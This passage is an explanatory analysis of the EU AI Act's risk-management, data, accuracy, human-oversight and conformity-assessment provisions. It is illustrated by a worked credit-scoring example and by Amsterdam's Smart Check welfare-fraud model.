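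Gasiola and colleagues would assess severity first and probability second. They argue that the Act implies this order because it bans certain practices, such as most live facial recognition by police, regardless of how often they do harm. That is a reasonable inference about the bans, but for Article 9 the order is more of a recommendation, because the article prescribes no method. They report that the Commission has not presented one either.

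They warn that this freedom invites "risk hacking", in which a provider picks whichever interpretation suits it. For instance, a provider could collect little data and assign zero probability to any harm it has not observed. If the software company tests 1,000 applications and finds no mix-ups, its data are still compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At a bank with 50,000 applicants a year, that would be about 150 people. Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would make a convenient choice easier to spot.

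### From 4,700 wrongful refusals to 2,820

A review by loan officers would lower the annual figure:

- Without review, the bank wrongly refuses 940 × 5 = 4,700 of its 50,000 applicants a year.
- If loan officers review the refusals and reverse 40% of the wrongful ones, 1,880 people get their loans after all.
- The remaining 2,820 do not. That is 5.64% of all applicants.

The 40% is an assumption about how the bank's staff will behave, and the software company can encourage that behaviour but not guarantee it.

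The company could argue that 2,820 wrongful refusals a year is acceptable because the review has removed two fifths of the harm. A critic could answer that the bank would still wrongly refuse more than 28,000 people in ten years. Article 9 does not settle the matter, because it sets no maximum number or percentage and no benchmark such as the error rate of human loan officers.

The duty to reduce risks as far as is technically feasible does not settle how much remaining risk is acceptable. A bank could avoid every wrongful refusal by lending to everyone who applies, but some borrowers would be harmed by debts they could not repay. Somebody has to decide how many wrongful refusals are worth accepting to prevent a bad loan, which is not a technical question.

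### Why violations of rights do not simply add up

The total of 2,820 gives every wrongful refusal equal weight. That may be good enough for a rough measure of lost opportunities, but it works badly for fundamental rights, which belong to each person separately.

In *Bindl v Commission*, a case that Gasiola and colleagues cite, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to one person because it had unlawfully transferred his personal data to a country outside the EU. The Commission's lawful handling of other people's data did not make this violation any smaller. The award also does not put a price on the right. At €400 each, 2,820 violations would come to €1,128,000, but they would not become acceptable if a company earned more than this from its system.

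Suppose 2,819 of the bank's wrongful refusals come from ordinary prediction errors and one happens because the system marked an applicant down for her ethnic origin. In a risk matrix, one case in 50,000 is rare and may count as low risk. It is still discrimination against the applicant, and halving the number of ordinary errors would not remedy it.

Numbers still matter, since a system that discriminates against a hundred people is clearly worse than one that discriminates against one. Gasiola and colleagues therefore propose ranking interferences with rights by severity, for example from low to very high, without converting them into money. A ranking can show that discrimination is worse than delay, but not how many delays would be as bad as one act of discrimination. In *EC consultation on High Risk AI* (2025), the research group d.pia.lab told the Commission that the more basic notion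 of a risk to fundamental rights remained unclear, even though Article 9 depends on it.

### Who decides

Article 9 requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not name the judge. In practice, the provider makes that judgment, as it runs the procedure and answers for compliance. A draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), states that the provider evaluates whether the residual risks are acceptable. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* likewise asks providers how they define "acceptable residual risk" and why they accept each remaining risk.

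So the software company decides about the 2,820, and Article 9 gives the applicants no say. The bank can decline to buy the system, and it must separately assess the effects on rights before first use. A market surveillance authority can later disagree with the company, but it would have no number to rely on either.

Data protection law, by contrast, requires an organisation to consult the data protection authority before processing data if it finds that the risk remains high despite its protective measures (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Article 9 does not require this consultation. The bank may have to carry out a data protection assessment of the same scoring system, so a regulator could still become involved, but only if the bank concludes that the risk remains high.

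Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) criticise this arrangement in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*. They argue that the EU reduced the trustworthiness of AI to the acceptability of its risks, and left developers and other technical experts to do most of the deciding about which risks are acceptable. Citizens may see the same risks differently, and people who have faced discrimination may have good reason to distrust a system that its developer finds acceptable. Smuha et al. (2021) had already objected, in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI*, that the proposed Act left providers too much discretion over politically charged matters.

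Laux and his co-authors also argue that trustworthiness requires continuing checks and accountability, and cannot be a label that a system earns before it is sold. They were writing about the 2021 proposal and about AI in public institutions. Their objection to who judges the risks still applies to the final law. Their objection to labels is weaker, because Article 9 requires providers to keep reviewing the risks after the sale, though they conduct the review themselves.

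### How much reduction is enough

The Commission took much of the wording of its 2021 proposal from the EU's rules on medical devices. The proposal would have required providers to reduce risks through design "as far as possible". Device law defines this phrase as reducing risks without worsening the balance between benefits and risks. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the Commission copied the phrase but left out the definition.

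They cite medical devices as a warning. In 2010 the Commission objected to ISO 14971, the risk management standard for these devices, because it allowed manufacturers to consider costs. After the change, an association of outside assessors reported uncertainty about when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to put the economic analysis in a separate document, and manufacturers kept weighing costs, but less openly.

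Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's version, which referred to risks "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The final law adopted only part of it.

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far must design reduce risks? | As far as possible | As far as technically feasible | As far as technically feasible |
| What is the test for residual risk? | Judged acceptable | Reasonably judged to be acceptable | Judged to be acceptable |
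| Who takes part? | Nobody named | Experts and external stakeholders, when relevant | Nobody named |
| Do benefits count? | Not mentioned | Providers weigh measures against the system's benefits and goals | Not mentioned |

Fraser and Bello y Villarino base a test of reasonableness on four factors from the law of negligence: how likely the harm is, how severe it is, what a precaution costs, and how far the precaution makes the activity less useful. They want risks to count for more than costs. Under one rule they recommend, "as low as reasonably practicable", a company may forgo a precaution only if the burden of taking it is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

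Suppose a second review of refused applications would cost €150,000 a year and reverse another 1,000 wrongful refusals, or €150 for each person who gets a loan. It would be hard to call that cost grossly disproportionate to the harm, so under that rule 2,820 wrongful refusals would not yet be acceptable. Although the rule sets no universal limit, it requires the company to compare the cost of a further measure with the harm it would prevent, and anyone who wants to stop adding measures must justify stopping.

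The final Article 9 may leave some room for such reasoning. It requires "appropriate and targeted" measures and an "appropriate balance" in implementing them, and it covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce. But providers have to infer the test from these phrases, and two careful providers could infer different tests.

Defenders of Article 9 can fairly reply that medical device manufacturers have long made this kind of judgement. They identify hazards, reduce them and judge the residual risk, then revise that judgement as reports come in from hospitals. A single legal limit on risk would also make no sense in a law that covers credit scores, exam software and border checks. An iterative procedure at least lets providers act on what they learn.

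The comparison with medical devices supports the AI Act's risk assessment procedure better than it supports the Act's lack of a criterion for acceptable risk. Device law requires manufacturers to weigh risks against benefits, and the patient who bears the risk of an operation usually stands to benefit from it. But an applicant wrongly refused a loan gets nothing in return, while the bank saves time and other customers may get cheaper credit.

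### Whether benefits should count

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) makes almost the opposite complaint to Laux and colleagues. He criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis, and argues that this and other faults lead to too much regulation in some areas and too little in others. The technology industry association CCIA Europe supported his paper, though this does not refute his argument.

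If the bank's loan officers in the lending example used to refuse 1,200 creditworthy people out of every 10,000 applicants, the system's 940 would be an improvement even before any review, sparing 1,300 people a year a wrongful refusal. Article 9 does not specify whether the software company may take that into account. Article 7, by contrast, requires the Commission to consider the size and likelihood of a system's benefits when it decides whether to add a use to Annex III.

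Gasiola and colleagues answer Ebers by interpreting the whole Act as a balancing exercise. They note that the ban on reading workers' emotions has an exception for medical and safety purposes, which shows that the legislators weighed a system's purpose against its harms. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, similarly describes the Act's approach to risk management as a compromise between protecting rights and securing the expected benefits of AI. Both accounts plausibly describe what the legislators did, but neither shows that a provider may do the same balancing for its own product. On the text of Article 9, Ebers seems to be right.

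Adding benefits to the test would not necessarily improve it, because the provider, which profits from the sale, would estimate the benefits as well as the risks. Such a test would need an outside check more than the present one does.

In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski (2023) doubts that risk regulation is the right tool for some of these problems. She argues that it usually assumes people will adopt a technology and tries to fix the technology's problems, when sometimes it would be better not to use it. She adds that risk regulation works poorly for harms that are hard to quantify, can make policy decisions look technical, and typically does not compensate the people it fails to protect.

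The Act partly addresses this by banning some uses outright. Article 9 can also, in principle, keep a system off the market, because a provider that finds the residual risk unacceptable may not sell it. But that decision would fall to a company that has already paid to develop the system. On compensation, Kaminski's description fits Article 9 exactly, because nothing in the article gives the 2,820 people a loan or any money. They would have to seek either under other laws.

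### What the draft standard requires

Companies hoped that a technical standard would make Article 9 more precise. Existing international standards give only limited help. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* that ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, sets out processes but does not explain how to verify compliance with the Act.

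The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a risk management standard specifically for the Act, prEN 18228. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the standard's drafters finished a version in December 2025 that covers risks to fundamental rights and explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people. The text went out for comment in May 2026, and according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German consultation ran until 11 November. The standard is still a draft, so following it does not yet give a provider a legal presumption of compliance.

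The draft borrows several concepts from product safety, including the "risk management file" of the medical device standard. It applies the same process to rights as to health and safety, with harm, probability and severity as the basic terms. It also excludes risks to organisations, so the software company could not comply by managing the bank's credit losses.

A separate annex on rights covers differences in how the law protects them and how to set criteria for acceptable interferences. The annex is "informative", which in a standard means that it offers guidance and imposes no requirements. The binding part requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels", as CEN-CENELEC put it in the section on scope.

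This is still better than letting a company decide case by case, because an assessor or authority can question a written criterion. But the software company could set its limit at 6% of applicants, and its 5.64% would pass. A more cautious competitor with an identical system might set the limit at 5% and have to keep working on the system. Both would need evidence for their choice, and the draft does not specify which limit is correct.

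## Testing accuracy, bias and human oversight

The software company needs test results to show that its scoring system stays within the limit it sets for residual risk. Articles 10 to 15 of the Act set out what the evidence must cover, but they specify no minimum accuracy for credit scores.

### The evidence a provider must produce

The European Commission's text of *Article 10* requires the data for training, validating and testing a system to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the setting where deployers will use the system. A credit model trained on data from salaried borrowers in Munich might fail this requirement at a bank in Andalusia whose customers live on seasonal work. The provider must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures against any it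 finds.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. Robustness means coping with errors and inconsistencies. If an applicant leaves the income field blank, for example, the system should return the form rather than read the blank as zero. Cybersecurity includes defences against "data poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identified legal shortcomings in the provisions on both. According to the European Union, a system now meets the cybersecurity requirement under the Omnibus if it meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products.

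The system must also record events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and let both the provider and the deployer monitor the system in use. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 12*, the Act sets minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use and who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. For a credit score, the company has to work out which events are relevant.

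The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, the metrics behind it and the circumstances that could change it. But the European Commission's *Article 13* requires them to report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that the technical documentation must also give the accuracy for specific groups. An authority that asked for this documentation could therefore discover that the system treats one group much worse than another, while the bank that uses it every day might not know.

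### The choices behind an accuracy figure

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues begin with a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. They describe four choices a developer has to make before an accuracy figure is meaningful: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what result is good enough. The Act requires the provider to list its metrics and justify them, but does not prescribe any of the four choices.

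The lending example shows how much depends on them. The software company tests its system on 10,000 applications from two groups. We assume for now that it knows who would have repaid.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Would repay | 6,400 | 1,500 | 7,900 |
| Would repay, but refused | 640 (10%) | 300 (20%) | 940 (11.9%) |
| Would not repay | 1,600 | 500 | 2,100 |
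| Would not repay, but approved | 320 (20%) | 100 (20%) | 420 (20%) |
| Correct decisions | 7,040 (88%) | 1,600 (80%) | 8,640 (86.4%) |

The overall accuracy is 86.4%, but a bank that approved everyone would be right 79% of the time. The overall figure also doesn't show that a creditworthy person in group B is twice as likely to be turned down as one in group A. Group B makes up only a fifth of the test, so its poor results barely lower the total.

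**Metrics.** Accuracy treats a wrongful refusal and a bad loan as equally serious. The bank may disagree. Imagine a rival model that makes 1,300 wrongful refusals but only 250 bad loans. Its accuracy is lower, at 84.5%. If one bad loan counts as much as *U* wrongful refusals, the two models cost:

- Original model: 940 + 420*U*
- Rival model: 1,300 + 250*U*

The rival performs better once *U* exceeds about 2.1. A bank that loses far more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one would choose the rival, which would leave another 360 creditworthy people without a loan.

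The system approves 88.1% of the people who would repay (its recall), and 94.3% of the people it approves do repay (its precision). A developer can combine the two into an F1 score, here 91.1%, but that score doesn't show which kind of error the system makes more often. Reporting the measures separately is more transparent, though the company then has to decide how good each one must be.

A test on a sample gives only an estimate. Developers often gauge its uncertainty by "bootstrapping", which means drawing many alternative test sets from the same data and seeing how much the result varies. For group B, the true rate of wrongful refusal probably lies between about 18% and 22%, so chance does not explain the gap with group A. Estimates for smaller groups are less certain. If the test includes only 20 creditworthy women under 25 from group B and the system refuses four of them, the true rate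 could be anywhere from about 8% to 42%. The company could miss serious discrimination against these women because it tested so few.

An obvious threshold for accuracy is the record of the people who did the job before. The bank's loan officers used to refuse 1,200 creditworthy people in every 10,000. Suppose 960 of them were in group A and 240 in group B. The system then does better overall but wrongly refuses 60 more people in group B than the officers did. Whether that is an "appropriate" level of accuracy depends on whether gains for one group can make up for losses to another, which Article 15 does not address.

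Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work because high-risk systems are too varied. Their argument is convincing for the Act as a whole, which covers uses as different as melanoma detection and exam marking, but less so for a single use. A regulator could require every provider of credit-scoring systems to report wrongful refusals by group and to justify any large gap, but no such rule appears to be planned. The researchers expect the draft European standard on accuracy, prEN 18229-2, to prescribe a procedure and leave the difficult choices to providers. Article 15 also tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but they found it uncertain whether anyone is developing them.

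### Why a system cannot be fair by every measure

The software company might fix the problem by halving the rate of wrongful refusal in group B to 10%. If nothing else changes, the system now wrongly refuses 150 creditworthy people in group B. Applicants who would repay then have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so do applicants who would not repay.

The groups are still unequal by other measures. The bank approves 76% of group A and 72.5% of group B. Of the applicants it refuses, 33% in group A and 27% in group B would have repaid. Applicants from group B could complain about their lower approval rate, and those from group A about being wrongly refused in a larger share of refusals.

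The cause is that 80% of group A would repay but only 75% of group B would. To bring group B's approval rate up to 76%, the bank would have to approve 70 more of its members. If all 70 were creditworthy, the wrongful refusal rate in group B would fall to 5.3%, about half that of group A. If none were, the share of group B applicants who would not repay but still get loans would rise from 20% to 34% of all those who would not repay. Either way, the error rates would no longer match. As long as the groups repay at different rates and the system makes mistakes, the company cannot equalise all these measures at once.

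This result does not always justify doing nothing. Halving group B's wrongful refusals narrowed the gap in approval rates from 11 points to 3.5, and the gap in the share of refusals that are wrong from about 10 points to 6. The company could not equalise all three measures, but it could improve the system on each of them. Article 10 does not specify which definition of fairness the company should use.

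### What lenders do not learn about refused applicants

So far the example has assumed that the company knows who would have repaid, which it normally does not. The bank finds out whether the people it approves repay, but it rarely learns whether the 2,620 people it refused would have repaid, because it never lent to them. Its records therefore do not show that 940 of those refusals were wrongful.

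The figures that do appear can be misleading. Among approved applicants, 5.3% of group A and 7.7% of group B default. The system already refuses creditworthy applicants from group B at twice the rate of those from group A, but an analyst who saw only the default figures might conclude that it is too generous to group B and should be stricter. If the company then retrained the model on approved loans alone, the people it had wrongly refused would still be missing from the data.

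There are ways to fill the gap, none of them very good:

- The bank could approve a random sample of the people the system would refuse. Out of 300 such loans, about 108 borrowers would repay and 192 would not, so the bank would lose money and some of the borrowers would end up with debts they could not manage.
- The company could check whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. But those lenders presumably had a reason to accept them, so they may not be typical.
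- It could estimate the missing outcomes with a statistical model, and the result would then depend on the model's assumptions.

Article 10 requires providers to identify gaps in their data that prevent compliance and to state how to address them. A careful company would therefore say in its file that it had estimated the 940. An assessor who saw only an accuracy figure should ask whether it covers every applicant or only those who got a loan.

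### Sensitive data and Article 4a

To compare the groups, the company has to know who belongs to group B. If the group is people under 30, the application form shows each applicant's age. If it is an ethnic or religious minority, the bank may not have the information, and the GDPR generally forbids processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation.

Article 4a, which the Omnibus added to the Act, makes an exception. A provider of a high-risk system may use these special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to the European Union, it must meet all of the following conditions:

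- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits on re-use apply, and the provider uses state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under documented controls and duties of confidentiality.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
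- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data were not enough.

Article 10(5) of the 2024 Act already contained such an exception, but only for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it, on the same conditions, to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The newly covered providers and deployers may test for bias in this way but are not required to.

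In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities supported the idea in principle, because undetected bias may harm more people than the test does. They objected that the Commission's proposal weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary", and asked for narrow limits on using the exception outside high-risk systems. The legislators restored the stricter wording and limited the extension to biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination.

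EDRi still considers the exception worrying. It argues that pseudonymisation protects detailed personal data poorly, since advanced AI tools can work out whose data it is, and that sensitive data will become a normal part of AI development. It also points out that regulators will find it harder to detect misuse in systems that are not high-risk, because most of the Act's duties do not apply to those systems.

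The point about re-identification is strong and a reason to enforce the conditions on access and deletion strictly. But it does not show that companies could find ethnic discrimination without data on ethnicity. Leaving that data out of the model does not remove the bias, because a postcode or job history can reveal much of the same information.

The conditions also create practical problems. If the bank collects applicants' ethnic origin, the ban on access by other parties seems to prevent it from passing the data to the software company. The bank could run the company's tests itself and return only totals, but Article 4a does not oblige it to. The duty to delete the data once the bias is corrected makes sense only if the bias will not come back.

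### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

In 2019 Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a model that would select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, so a wrongful selection could be distressing. Officials had reason to be careful because the Dutch state had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud in an earlier scandal over childcare benefits. The government resigned over that scandal in 2021.

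The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the city's extensive efforts to avoid a repetition. The city chose a model whose predictions people can interpret. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age, as well as stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. Comments from the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, led the city to drop some variables, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

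The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. This caused a problem similar to the one in lending, because the city had results only for people it had chosen to investigate. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city judged that more than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

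The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Caseworkers were biased in the other direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

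How biased the model looked depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original version:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flags wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate whom it flags | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

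Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, while Dutch applicants fared worse on the last measure. The city chose to equalise the second, so that each group would bear a similar burden of wrongful investigations. It reweighted the training data, and the gap almost disappeared. The city announced in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at selecting applications to investigate.

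A live pilot from June to August 2023 contradicted both statements. The model screened every incoming application, this time with real consequences. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but the number went up, and the chance of finding a real problem hardly changed. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the project.

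Lighthouse Reports suspects that the unusual training data caused the surplus of investigations, which a higher threshold could have corrected, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Its analysis is limited because the city ran the tests itself, returned only totals for privacy reasons, and could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The outlet compares the search for fairness to whack-a-mole, saying that less bias by one definition always means more by another. The lending example shows that this is not always true, but it did happen in Amsterdam, where the gap in the share of wrong flags grew.

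Under Article 10, an assessor would have had good reason to question Smart Check's training data. But the corrected model passed the city's own test, and only live use showed that the correction had not held. The city could stop fairly easily because it had planned the pilot as a trial and measured results by group. Stopping would cost a software company much more if it had already sold its system to fifty banks.

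### Whether people catch the system's errors

If testing misses an error, the Act relies on people to notice it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the Act doesn't require this second check when a loan is refused.

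Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that responsibility for automation bias is divided unevenly between providers and deployers. The software company can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides how much time its staff have to act on it. With 50,000 applicants a year, the system refuses 13,100 people. A single loan officer reviewing every refusal would have to handle about 52 each working day.

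*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment in which the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, tested how professionals use AI advice. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, then decided how much of an investment to pay back to a lender. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model: a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, and a "fair" AI, which left both out.

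Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 had advice from the generic one. The researchers told those with AI advice which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

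The participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias, because participants overrode its advice in part to suit their own preferences. But even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their reaction as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

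Article 14 relies heavily on awareness, but the participants knew that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, and it influenced them anyway. The experiment was artificial, with small payments and no real careers or loans at stake, so it cannot predict how often a particular bank's staff will correct errors. But it shows that a system can sway people who distrust it, and that their corrections may introduce new bias. The European Commission (2025) concluded from the study that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

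*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the American technology policy scholar Ben Green, surveys 41 such policies and argues that people cannot do the oversight they require. In his view, the policies therefore create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty algorithms. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. Green was writing about governments, but a bank could also avoid responsibility for faulty software by pointing to the loan officers who oversee it.

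### Designing oversight and testing it

The reply is that these failures come from particular arrangements, which better design and training can improve. In interviews, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend training, feedback and regular checks of the overrides for bias. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has written a guideline on Article 14.

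A lending case study by HIIG, a Berlin research institute, found human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. The bank could send its loan officers only the borderline refusals, with more time for each and access to information missing from the model's data, such as a letter from a new employer. That seems more promising than asking them to glance at all 13,100, but it would not help a creditworthy applicant to whom the system gives a very low score with high confidence.

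The company can test whether such a design works, although compliance checks may not require it to. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that traditional compliance testing cannot easily deal with effective oversight. In the catalogue of checks by Buscemi and colleagues, for example, five of the seven methods for robustness and accuracy test how the system behaves, while all seven for human agency and oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over or that a log exists. A system could pass all seven controls even if no operator ever corrected a mistake.

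A real test would mix refused applications with known outcomes into the loan officers' normal work and count how many wrongful refusals they reversed. So far, the company has assumed that they would reverse 40%, or 1,880 a year. It would also need to count reversals by group, because the review could widen the relative gap between groups. If the officers reversed wrongful refusals for 1,600 people in group A and only 280 in group B, the total would still be 1,880. But the rate of wrongful refusal would fall from 10% to 5% in group A and only from 20% to about 16% in group B, so group B's rate would go from double group A's to more than triple.

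The bank could detect this in ordinary use only if the logs covered the officers' work as well as the system's. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs typically record inputs, outputs and errors, but miss breakdowns in how people delegate to a system and oversee it. A log might show that the system scored an applicant at 9:14 and an officer confirmed the refusal at 9:15, but not whether the officer opened the file.

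## Certifying a system by self-assessment or through an outside body

Before the software company may sell the scoring system, someone has to check its risk file and test results against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. For a credit score, the company does this itself, so no outsider has to review the 940 wrongful refusals in every 10,000 applications, or the finding that the system refuses creditworthy people in group B twice as often as those in group A.

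### Who assesses which system

The EU AI Act's *Article 43* provides several routes, depending on why the system is high-risk.

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, including credit, hiring, education and policing | The provider, through internal control |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
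| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Products covered by section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard. Once it has been cited in the EU's Official Journal, those who follow it are presumed to comply. Common specifications are a substitute that the Commission can write itself.

As the table shows, Article 43 treats missing standards inconsistently. When no standards exist, the provider of a facial recognition system has to use an outside assessor, but the provider of a credit-scoring system still assesses itself. Outside assessment is most useful when there is no agreed way to measure compliance, yet Article 43 does not require it for systems used in decisions about loans, jobs or school places.

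A biometrics provider can normally choose any notified body. If the system is for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The Omnibus added a special arrangement for systems that the AI Office supervises, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. According to the European Union, the AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment these systems need, but the Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, and the provider pays.

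For products, the assessor checks the AI requirements as part of the usual procedure, so the maker of a surgical robot should not need two separate assessments. The Omnibus changed this route too:

- The assessment now covers the manufacturer's quality management system, and the surveillance rules of Annex VII apply afterwards.
- A product that also has a use listed in Annex III follows the product procedure.
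- Notified bodies already designated under product law can assess the AI requirements if they meet certain conditions on independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.
- Manufacturers do not need an outside assessor merely because a product contains a high-risk safety component, if product law does not require one.

The rule on safety components is hard to reconcile with another sentence in the same paragraph of Article 43. Some product laws let manufacturers assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards. Article 43 allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. A toy maker with no AI standards to follow would then seem to need an outside assessor because of the AI, which the rule on safety components appears to exclude. The Commission will have to explain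 how the two fit together.

### The three checks of internal control

Internal control, under the EU AI Act's *Annex VI*, consists of three checks:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. This system is the set of written procedures by which a company designs, tests and corrects its products and assigns responsibility for them.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements, from risk management to accuracy.
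3. It verifies that the way it designed and developed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after the sale, are consistent with the documentation.

Annex VI does not require a new test. The software company's reviewer can read the existing test report, see that 5.64% of applicants are wrongly refused after review, note that this is below the company's own limit of 6%, and move on. The annex also does not require the reviewer to be independent of the developers, so the engineer who chose the metrics may also approve them. A conscientious company would separate the two jobs and its reviewer would ask why group B does so badly, but a careless company could complete the same three checks without doing either.

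Letting the provider assess its own system has some advantages. The provider knows the system better than an outside assessor, already has the data, and can fix a fault as soon as it finds it. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives some support to this view. It describes a full cycle of self-certification for a facial emotion recognition system, carried out with an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The first version of the system had too little demographic variety in its data and made uncertain predictions. Working through the catalogue led to a new version that was more accurate, more reliable and fairer across demographic groups.

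The researchers examined only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness, so we can conclude little about oversight, transparency, privacy or security. They also could not establish that the system complied with the Act, because the harmonised standards were incomplete and a catalogue cannot replace them. The study therefore shows that a structured self-assessment can improve a system when the assessors want to find faults, but not what happens when finding one would delay a product launch. A company selling this kind of system could not currently rely on such a self-assessment, because emotion recognition is a biometric use and, without the standards, its provider would need a notified body.

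### The steps of an outside assessment

Annex VII sets out what a notified body does. For a company that sells software for identifying people in a crowd, the assessment would run as follows.

1. The company applies to a notified body, submits its documentation, and declares that it has not made the same application to another one.
2. The notified body assesses the quality management system and gives reasons for its decision.
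3. It examines the technical documentation. Where relevant and necessary, it gets full access to the data that the company used for training, validation and testing.
4. It can ask for more evidence or further tests. If the company's own tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
5. If all other reasonable ways of verifying compliance have failed, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters.
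6. It issues a certificate or refuses one. If the training data are the problem, the company must retrain the system before applying again.
7. It audits the company periodically after that, and can test the system again during those audits.

Assessment by an outside body is much more demanding than internal control, at least on paper. An assessor with the right to see the test data could discover, for instance, that it contained hardly any pictures of older women, which a summary of the results might not reveal.

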